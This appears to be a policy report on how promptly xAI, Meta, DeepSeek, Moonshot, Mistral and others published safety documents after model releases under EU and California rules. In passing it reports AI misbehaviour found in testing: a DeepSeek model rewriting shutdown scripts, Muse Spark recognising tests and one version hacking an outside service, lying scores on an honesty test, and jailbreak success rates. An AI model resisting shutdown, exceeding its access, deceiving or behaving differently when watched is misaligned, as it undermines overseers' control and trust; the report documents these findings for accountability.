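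Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped testing Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the results would have warranted more safeguards. He also pointed out that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this behaviour and said it had changed the model's instructions.

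xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch. Google's delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about half as long. An earlier version of the Grok 4 card could have existed, but not before Nolan's article of 17 July, so the delay was at least eight days. xAI put the same "Last updated" label on its safety framework that December, so the label may be routine and 42 days is probably right.

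The results would have been relevant to users in July, but xAI had not yet published them. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

The card doesn't show whether those filters were in place on 9 July. xAI described its safeguards "as of this writing" and tested the versions "now available to our customers, including in the EU". The results therefore describe how Grok 4 behaved in late August, and the card doesn't show what xAI knew when it released the model.

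The EU duties began to apply 24 days after the launch and 18 days before the date on the card. The reference to EU customers suggests that xAI had the EU in mind when it wrote the card. But EU law did not require a public card, and the criticism in July could also have prompted xAI to publish.

### The safety framework

xAI's Seoul pledge set a deadline for its safety framework: the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August. xAI refers to specific parts of it in the Grok 4 card, so it was ready by about 20 August.

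Gallagher calls the August version six months late, which is correct if the deadline was the Paris summit and the draft didn't count. But xAI had also promised in the draft to publish a revised version within three months, by May. By that deadline, the framework was a little over three months late.

The new framework set an unusually clear limit by saying that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 was within the limit at 43 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework, although the model had scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

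Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI's later work supports her. For Grok 4.5, the company built a test of whether a coding agent claims to have done work it hasn't, so it evidently came to think dishonesty in coding models was worth measuring. In August 2025, however, it had published a rule and then made an exception to it within about a week.

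### Releases after Grok 4

The table counts public betas as public access, but not tests limited to selected companies.

| Model | Public access | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Probably 20 August 2025 | Probably 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | Not established | Unknown |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Not established | Unknown |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Not established | Unknown |
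| Grok 4.20 | Probably February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | Perhaps seven weeks |
| Grok 4.3 | By 27 May 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 or 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 5 or 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Probably none |
| Grok 4.7 | After 12 August 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

xAI may have published the cards for two of its three late-2025 releases, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1, on time. The evidence is indirect. Gallagher criticised xAI over both models' MASK scores but not over late cards, although in the same article she faulted Google for a seven-day gap. If so, xAI improved quickly on Grok 4, and did so before California's law took effect.

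Grok 4.3 was released no later than 27 May, the date Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists for a preview on Google's service. xAI's own customers may have had the model sooner.

### Grok 4.20 and the beta

Whether a beta counts as a release matters most for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the model as already available in xAI's web and mobile apps. A public beta probably opened in mid-February, though the exact day is unconfirmed. If it did, the card came about seven weeks later, a longer delay than for Grok 4. There is no sign of an earlier version of the card.

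xAI could argue that a beta changes too often for a card to stay accurate, and most of the results are indeed for the "final deployed checkpoint", the finished version of the model. Google made a similar argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But xAI also wrote that it had run safety tests throughout training and had given outside evaluators an early version. It could have published those results when the beta opened and updated them in April.

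If Grok 4.20 is a frontier model under California's law, xAI had to publish a transparency report on the first day of the beta. The company has not published the training figures needed to determine whether the model qualifies.

xAI does accept that the law applies to the company. In its framework of 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that the document "complies with" the act. It replaced that framework with a new version (2026) on 30 June 2026. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models, but it doesn't say when.

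The Grok 4.20 card also appears to follow California's list of required contents. It has short passages on supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as a website and an email address for inquiries. The Grok 4 card had no passages on languages or restrictions. The new card leaves out the model's release date, which the law also requires and which would have shown how late the card was.

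### Grok 4.5

According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk announced on 28 June 2026 that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at the two companies. California probably wouldn't treat the private beta as deployment, because the companies were testing the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, while PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the public would get access on 9 July.

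SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), an apparently AI-written article, also reported that the model had launched without a card. The launch was public, although xAI had not yet added Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps. Software developers could use the model through xAI's API, and every user of Cursor, a popular coding tool, had access to it.

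xAI may have prepared the card for Grok 4.5's later EU launch, which could explain the card's date. The model was at first unavailable in the EU, according to a summary of the Axios story, and SaveMyLeads, a software company, wrote on its blog that EU access was expected in mid-July.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. That chapter required xAI to give the AI Office a Model Report, or at least an interim one, when Grok 4.5 reached the EU market. If Grok 4.5 is a frontier model, xAI could have met that deadline in mid-July and still been late in California, unless it had published the required information elsewhere by the first launch.

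xAI wrote that the Grok 4.5 card's primary purpose was to describe the model's capabilities. The card includes tests on cyberattacks, biology and honesty, but no section on loss of control, which the Grok 4.20 card had covered with an audit for sabotage. As part of SpaceX, xAI almost certainly counts as a large developer under California law, so if it assessed loss-of-control risk for Grok 4.5 under its framework, it should have published a summary of the assessment.

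xAI revised the card on 20 July without listing the changes. In the first version, Grok 4.5 led three models on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a score of zero because it had refused the tasks. SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1 percent, measured without its usual safeguards, and places Grok 4.5 third of six. The revision also seems to have introduced an error. The scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on a search test fell from about 85 percent to 38.4 and 40.7 percent, exactly their scores on an unrelated database test.

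### Grok 4.6 and the case for a lasting change

SiliconANGLE reported the release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August, the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed that xAI had again released a model without a card. Like Park's article, which Forkast also published, it appears to be AI-written. Its author may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted the card after the article was written.

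The first version of the card was public within five days of the launch, because xAI corrected results from it on 17 August, according to the card's changelog. The corrected results included those on hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. Because xAI listed its changes this time, the card's history is easier to check than the Grok 4.5 card's.

Grok 4.6 also reached the EU on launch day. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated to cover the new model, gives 12 August as both the date of the update and the day Grok 4.6 entered the EU market. In the same document, xAI answered "No" when asked whether it had signed a code with copyright commitments, which is consistent with it having signed only the safety chapter. If xAI timed the Grok 4.5 card to that model's EU launch, the single launch date for Grok 4.6 would help explain why its card was on time.

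xAI has changed in one respect. Before August 2025 it released Grok models without publishing safety tests, and it has since published cards repeatedly, including for its last two models with known card dates. It is less clear that xAI now publishes on time. Leaving out betas would make the Grok 4.20 card look better, but it wouldn't help with Grok 4.5, which was late even when counted from its full launch. One card that was probably on time is too little to establish a habit, and the date of the Grok 4.7 card would be useful further evidence.

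Even short delays in publishing model cards matter more at xAI's current pace of releases. In June, Musk said the company intended to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026. Grok 4.5 was xAI's newest model for about five weeks, and its users had no model card for most of the first week.

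## Meta: from Llama 4 to the Muse Spark safety reports

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and probably published its safety report 5 to 11 days later, although the report's cover date would make the gap 20 days. California's law had been in force for three months. Whether Meta broke it depends partly on how much computing power it used to train the model, which it has not disclosed. The report for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, is dated the same day as the release.

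### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Microsoft's catalogue reproduces the model card under the title *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, with the same release date. Meta probably published the card with the models, so critics of Llama 4 objected to how little the company disclosed.

The card's safety passage, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of critical risk. Meta described methods such as consulting experts and trying to provoke harmful answers, but the passage contains no results. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, Meta also made developers who deploy the models responsible for testing their own applications. That is reasonable for a downloadable model, since Meta can't control what others build with it, but those developers need Meta's own results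 as a starting point.

A week after the launch, Kilo Code's *Llama 4* (2025) criticized Meta for not publishing a detailed paper, as it had for Llama 3. The complaint was mainly about training and methods, but there was also doubt about which models Meta's published results described. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, says that Meta tuned special versions to do well on benchmarks, reported their scores and then released different models. These were capability scores, not safety results, but test results of either kind are of little use to people who have a different model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical reference published nine months after the launch, reviews only the safeguards and evaluations that were already public.

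### When the Muse Spark report went online

Muse Spark was the first model from a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta released it to the public on 8 April 2026 in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), summarised Meta's safety findings in a few paragraphs. A second post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), presented a new safety framework and a new kind of document, the Safety & Preparedness Report, which would contain test results and the reasons for Meta's release decisions.

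The cover of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, but a version was public earlier. On Monday 20 April, Williams wrote that Meta had released a 158-page safety report "last week", which puts the first version between 13 and 19 April. The file dated 28 April is probably a revision. The changes may be small, since the file is about as long as the version Williams described (its last appendix begins on page 156).

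Other evidence fits that week. The security company Irregular tested the model for Meta, and its results were public by 17 April, when Help Net Security added them to its earlier article about the launch, *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*.

Meta's own posts could suggest an earlier date. The launch post now refers readers to the report for the full results, and in the second post Meta listed the report among the work it was detailing "today". But Meta could have edited either post after the launch. In the second post, it also wrote that its reports "will show" how it was meeting its standards. AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, an apparently automated summary of that post, describes Meta as promising to issue the report in future. That is weak evidence, but it agrees with Williams. An archived copy of either post from 8 April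 could settle the question.

The two posts have too little detail to count as a safety document. They contain conclusions and a general description of the testing, and Meta left the specific evaluations to the report.

### What the report added

The report's most important finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks described in its framework, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

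Neither launch post mentions the "high risk" rating. Meta wrote on 8 April that Muse Spark was within safe margins "given its deployment context". That statement is consistent with the report, but readers could not tell from it how much the conclusion depended on the safeguards.

The report also shows that Muse Spark's safeguards were easier to get around than those of two competitors in a test covering forbidden requests in general. An automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break content rules 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate set of dangerous biology requests, Muse Spark had the highest refusal score of the four models compared, at 98 percent.

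Meta did include one awkward result in the launch post. Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that does this may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In the report, Meta added that its follow-up work had found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

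According to Meta, the report documents pre-release tests, and the company fixed most of the weaknesses an outside team had found before launch. If so, Meta published its results late but did not test the model late. That is less serious than the doubt about whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that the model could carry out individual attack techniques but not complete a whole attack, which supports one of Meta's conclusions.

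The schedule may partly explain the delay, since Apollo tested a version from shortly before launch, which left little time to write up the results. But Meta had already postponed the model from March because of weak performance, according to a New York Times article that Williams cites. It could have held the launch for another week or two to finish the safety report.

### Did Meta break California's law?

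If Muse Spark was a frontier model under SB 53, Meta had to publish a transparency report by the model's launch on 8 April. Meta published the safety report after that date, so its compliance would depend on what else it had published by then.

The two posts provided part of the risk summaries that the law requires. Meta named the risks it had assessed, stated its conclusions and described Apollo's findings. It left out the "high risk" rating, which made the summary less informative, but it is debatable whether a summary of results has to include a rating from before the safeguards were added.

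The posts cover the simpler items less well. Neither lists the languages Muse Spark supports, the restrictions on its use, or a way to contact Meta. The company may have put this information on another page or in a separate, short California report, but there is no good evidence either way.

The other uncertainty is whether Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Meta wrote in the launch post that its new methods could match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. That doesn't show how much computing power Meta used to train Muse Spark, because it could have used what it saved to make a better model. The comparison also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, whereas California's total includes later stages.

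Maverick's training run gives a sense of scale. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) and then by six. Meta lists 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Muse Spark would have needed about 45 times as much training compute to reach California's threshold. Meta called it "small and fast by design" and said larger models were in development, which makes such an increase less likely. Kahn (2026) reported that Meta's benchmark results put Muse Spark close to the leading models on many tasks, but this is weak evidence of a larger training run, because Anthropic set records that year with models below the threshold.

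Muse Spark was therefore probably below the threshold, though only Meta has the training figures to confirm this. If so, California did not require a report for it. If the model was above the threshold, Meta may have broken the law, unless it had published the missing information elsewhere.

There is no known public complaint about the delay, reply from Meta, or action by the state. The Midas Project's complaints that spring concerned four other developers. The lack of complaints or state action is only weak evidence that Meta complied, because outsiders lacked the training figures and, as Williams noted, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview the day before had overshadowed the launch.

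### Muse Spark in the EU

A launch in the United States does not start the EU's deadlines, but Muse Spark may have reached Europe the same day. In a separate newsroom announcement, also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote that the app and website would get the model's new modes "everywhere they are available today". If either was already open to users in an EU country, Muse Spark was on the EU market from 8 April. Only the new features, such as shopping, would start in the United States. Meta also promised to bring the modes and features to more countries in the following weeks but did not name them.

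The safety report's date probably matters little under EU law, because Meta had not signed the Code of Practice and so had not promised a Model Report by release day. Meta still had to publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

That summary was public by July at the latest. *Muse Spark* (2026), an audit by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, records that Meta last updated it on 8 July. The auditors assessed the summary on 21 July and gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It scored lowest on synthetic and other data, with 16 percent for transparency and zero for usefulness.

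It is unknown when Meta first published the summary. If the summary was new on 8 July and the model reached the EU on 8 April, the summary was 91 days late. But Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, so it may have revised an existing summary for the new version. The auditors noted that an earlier version seemed to have existed but was missing. Their note mistakenly refers to "MAI Image 2", a different model, so they may have copied the remark from another audit. The Commission could not yet impose fines during those three months.

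### Contemplating mode and the later versions

Meta's later releases have a mixed record, partly because several dates are missing.

| Model | Public access | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Probably 5 April 2025 | Probably none |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Between 13 and 19 April 2026 | 5 to 11 days |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradual, announced 8 April 2026 | Probably 3 June 2026 | Up to 56 days |
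| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Probably none |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 2 September 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

Contemplating mode has several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta announced it with Muse Spark and said it would roll out gradually on meta.ai. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June. The report was on time if Meta held the mode back until June, but if some users had it in April, they waited up to eight weeks for the report.

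The first Muse Spark report did not fill that gap, because Meta ran the report's tests on the model's ordinary Thinking mode. As with Google's Deep Think, it is debatable whether a new way of running an existing model needs its own document. Meta concluded in June that Contemplating might amplify the model's abilities but brought no new kinds of risk, and that the existing safeguards were adequate. That conclusion supports treating the mode as an extension of Muse Spark, although users would not have had it in April.

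Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has 9 July on its cover, the same date on which Weiss (2026) reported the model's release in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Ordinary users got the model about two weeks later, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta makes Muse Spark 1.1 available to consumers, debuts new Facebook features* (2026) reported on 24 July. Meta's report came before the consumer launch and was probably on time for the first release. Meta again found that the model reached "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control.

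News coverage later made that finding on loss of control less reassuring. According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, after a vendor had left test environments online with their safeguards disabled. The incident's exact date is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether Meta could have disclosed it in the July report.

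Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 to software developers on 2 September. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), links to a report on how Meta ran its evaluations, but the date of any full safety report is not established. Meta held back the most powerful setting, "max reasoning", until it had finished more safety tests. This was more cautious than its handling of Contemplating, which it announced in April and documented in June. The delay would help readers only if Meta published the new results when it released the setting. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the company had increased safety spending but had not yet had to pause any work.

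Muse Spark 1.2 was already available by then, but its release date and the date of any safety report are unconfirmed. The Next Web reported that Meta still planned to let people download the model. A downloadable version would need a new assessment, even if Meta had published a report on time for the hosted version, because people running their own copies could avoid the monitoring Meta relies on in its products.

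## Developers that the rules bind weakly or not at all

The main Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not routinely publish a safety document on release day. They tend to publish performance results at launch, while the earliest dated safety tests of their recent models come from outsiders. DeepSeek has changed the most. It published a basic model card within three days of its April 2026 release, and in December it adopted a policy that requires future cards to cover risks.

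If developers everywhere had started publishing safety documents on time, a shared custom would be a more likely cause than the law. Chinese developers are a useful test because none has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and California's law probably doesn't cover most of their models. They still have duties under the AI Act when they enter the EU market, and China has its own rules.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Chinese rules require developers to register algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. A Chinese developer can therefore complete every assessment the law requires before launch without publishing a safety document.

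### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company describes a more efficient design and claims performance comparable to GPT-5. Such a report helps engineers understand how a model works and performs, but it doesn't replace an account of how the developer tested for dangerous abilities.

The V3.2 model card came later. DeepSeek (2026) gives its publication date as 17 April 2026 but dates its last update to 6 January, before publication. DeepSeek may have finished the text in January and posted it in April, which would make the card 137 days late. Or it may have swapped the two labels, in which case the delay was 36 days.

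The V4 card also has conflicting dates, but they are closer together. DeepSeek (2026) dates the card's update to 24 April, the day it released the model, and the card's publication to 27 April, so the card was at most three days late. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) described the two V4 models as previews, so DeepSeek documented them without waiting for a finished version.

Neither card contains any safety test results. Both cover the model's design, licence, intended uses and training data. The EU's standard documentation form covers much the same topics, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so DeepSeek probably had EU law in mind when it wrote the cards. They are of some use to a company that wants to build on the model, but they don't count as safety documents.

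A rough calculation shows which rules might apply to V4-Pro, the larger V4 model. It has 49 billion active parameters, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the amount of training data needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 tokens

V4-Pro would reach the EU threshold if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens, about one and a half times what Meta lists for Llama 4 Maverick. Reaching California's threshold would take 340 trillion. V4-Pro could plausibly be near the EU threshold, but it is probably well below California's, even counting later stages of training.

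DeepSeek released its next major version with less publicity. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, found the model available on 12 August without any obvious announcement page, and DeepSeek released the weights later.

The earliest dated safety results for this version came 106 days later, on 26 November, in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the report, but Concordia AI ran the tests and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The evaluators judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas they tested. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The evaluators urged caution about this result because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

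The comparison with and without guardrails is particularly useful for an open-weight model, because DeepSeek's own filters don't come with the downloaded weights. People who downloaded the model in August had to wait until late November for Concordia's results, and DeepSeek could not have withdrawn their copies if the findings had been worse.

DeepSeek published its first risk policy on 3 December, a week after the Concordia report. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that future model cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it released the model. DeepSeek will also test models without guardrails before releasing their weights, and approve online access and downloads separately.

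DeepSeek's new policy sorts models into three levels by comparing them with existing ones. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area is at the lowest level there and can follow the standard release procedure. Based on Concordia's findings, the August model would probably have been at that level. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek's policy calls for a statement in the card whatever the level.

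The four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy (cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control) closely match those in the EU's Code, and the policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk". DeepSeek also drew on red lines from a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. As of early December, DeepSeek was not known to have released a model under the policy, so it is too soon to say whether it will publish the risk statements on release day.

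### Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Alibaba

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot published a blog post about the model that day, promised the weights by 27 July and said a technical report would follow. No date for a safety document has been confirmed.

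Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the first safety results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, seven days after its launch. In the simulated attack on a company network described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

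Moonshot's two-stage launch left 11 days between public access and the deadline for releasing the weights. A developer could use such a gap to publish its safety results before it releases the weights, which it can't undo. The two institutes completed a preliminary assessment of one risk in a week, even with limits on which tests they could run.

Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, published a technical report on GLM-5 in February 2026 that includes a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, the software-exploitation test that xAI reported for Grok 4.5. Anthropic uses CyberGym as part of its cyber risk assessment, but Zhipu presented the score as evidence of the model's ability, and the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. A safety document can include the same score, but it has to explain what the result means for the decision to release the model. The institute also reports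 that Zhipu released the same version it had put through its final safety evaluations, although the institute found no details of those evaluations.

The institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, but it credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The exact release date of Qwen 3.5 Max is unconfirmed, so any delay is unknown.

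### Mistral and other Western developers

Mistral AI is the most informative Western case because it is based in France and signed the whole Code of Practice. It must meet the EU's basic documentation duties, which are somewhat lighter for openly licensed models, and must send the AI Office a Model Report for any model with systemic risk. California's duties would apply only if Mistral trained a model above the state's threshold.

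The Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3, and it gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies it assessed. Mistral may still have complied fully, because it could have sent a Model Report to the AI Office without publishing it. The case shows that signing the Code does not by itself lead a developer to publish its safety tests. Free Systems lists a card for a later model, Mistral Medium 3.5, which was released in May 2026, but the day Mistral published the card is not established.

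Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling in July 2026. Free Systems lists a card for Inkling, again without an exact date. The company isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. If Inkling is a frontier model under California's law, Thinking Machines had to publish at least the basic report on release day.

Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code. Both easily exceed California's revenue threshold, so they would have to publish the fuller California report for any frontier model. NVIDIA also exceeds the threshold, but it is not on the list of signatories. The timing of the three companies' safety documents is not established, so these documents can't yet help show whether the law made a difference.

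The table separates what developers published from outside tests.

| Model | Public access | Developer's document | Outside safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Card without safety results, 36 or 137 days later | Not established |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | Card without safety results, at most 3 days later | Not established |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 12 August 2026 | Not established | 106 days later |
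| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Launch post, with a technical report promised | 7 days later |
| GLM-5 | By 3 June 2026 | Technical report, February 2026 | Not established |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | By 3 June 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | May 2026 | Card, exact date not established | Not established |
| Inkling | July 2026 | Card, exact date not established | Not established |

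### Surveys across the industry

Several surveys compare many developers' documentation, but they measure how much companies disclose and not how soon.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks and effects on society. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, Meta's from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

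That decline cannot show that the new laws failed, because the models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) include Llama 4, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and o3, which all came out before the EU duties began to apply. The method may also favour some companies, because seven, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

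The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and concentrates on safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. On a scale where 4.3 is the highest mark, the overall scores were:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
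| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

None of the 37 indicators measures timing. DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to F in the summer 2026 edition, even though between the two it published its V4 card with far less delay than its V3.2 card. Publishing a card promptly but without safety results would do little to raise a developer's grade from a panel that assesses the quality of safety testing.

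*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest sample of open-weight models, the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a model card, and 75.2 percent had fields specifically about safety. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain more safety-related words than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity barely predicted how much its card covered.

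Counting words is a crude method, since a sentence warning that a model "may generate harmful content" counts even if no testing supports it. The survey also covers a single day, so it can't distinguish a card published at launch from one added a year later. Still, the survey shows that nearly all popular open-weight models have some kind of card, including those from developers outside the reach of California's law, though publishing safety results is much less common.

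*AI Transparency Atlas* reports a similar gap in its sample of 100 model cards. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the technical categories, but the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half.

### Differences other than the law

Chinese developers' safety documents could differ from those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic even if the law were the same everywhere. Their home regulators ask for different information, and their models are usually somewhat less capable than the best American ones, so the developers can argue that a new release adds little danger to what is already available.

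Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, averaging around five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may demand documents that ordinary chatbot users don't ask for, whatever the law requires.

Whether a developer releases its model weights is the difference that is hardest to separate from the effect of the law. Developers of open-weight models may feel less need to publish safety tests because outsiders can run their own, though only once the weights are public. Meta's record suggests that openness matters within a single American company. Its model card for the open-weight Llama 4 apparently gave no safety results, while its later report on Muse Spark, a model it kept on its own servers, did. But between those two releases,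 Meta also set up a new AI division and California's law took effect.

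## Length, testing time and reuse in documents published on time

A developer could publish a safety document on release day by writing less, testing less or reusing an older model's results. Most recent documents have more pages than those of early 2025. Outside testers often get only days with a new model, but this was already true before August 2025. Developers commonly reuse older results, which is often reasonable but can leave gaps where a new test was most needed.

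### Page counts

Researchers comparing release documents online on 3 July 2026 counted 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The GPT-5.6 count must be for the preview card, because OpenAI dated the full card 9 July. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 80 pages. The table adds counts for other documents. Some counts include the cover and others use the last page number, so small differences are not meaningful.

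| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, first version | April 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card | May 2025 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 card | November 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Flash card | December 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 card | April 2026 | 232 |
| GPT-5.5 card | April 2026 | 43 |
| Muse Spark safety report | April 2026 | 158 |
| GPT-5.6 card | July 2026 | 80 |
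| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | October 2026 | At least 90 |

Google's figures are the most useful for judging whether publishing on time makes documents shorter, because Google used to publish late. Its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was late and very short, while the Argon report was on time, or nearly so, and at least 15 times as long. Anthropic's cards have also grown a great deal, but none is known to have been late, so their growth is weak evidence on this question.

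Page counts are a poor measure of substance, however. The GPT-5.6 card is almost twice as long as the GPT-5.5 card, but it covers three models and plots many results at several levels of reasoning effort. Its lines of text are also about a quarter shorter, so the same text fills more pages. The 26-page count for Gemini 3 depends on which documents the researchers included. Samadi points out that Google spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a framework report and a supplement on methods.

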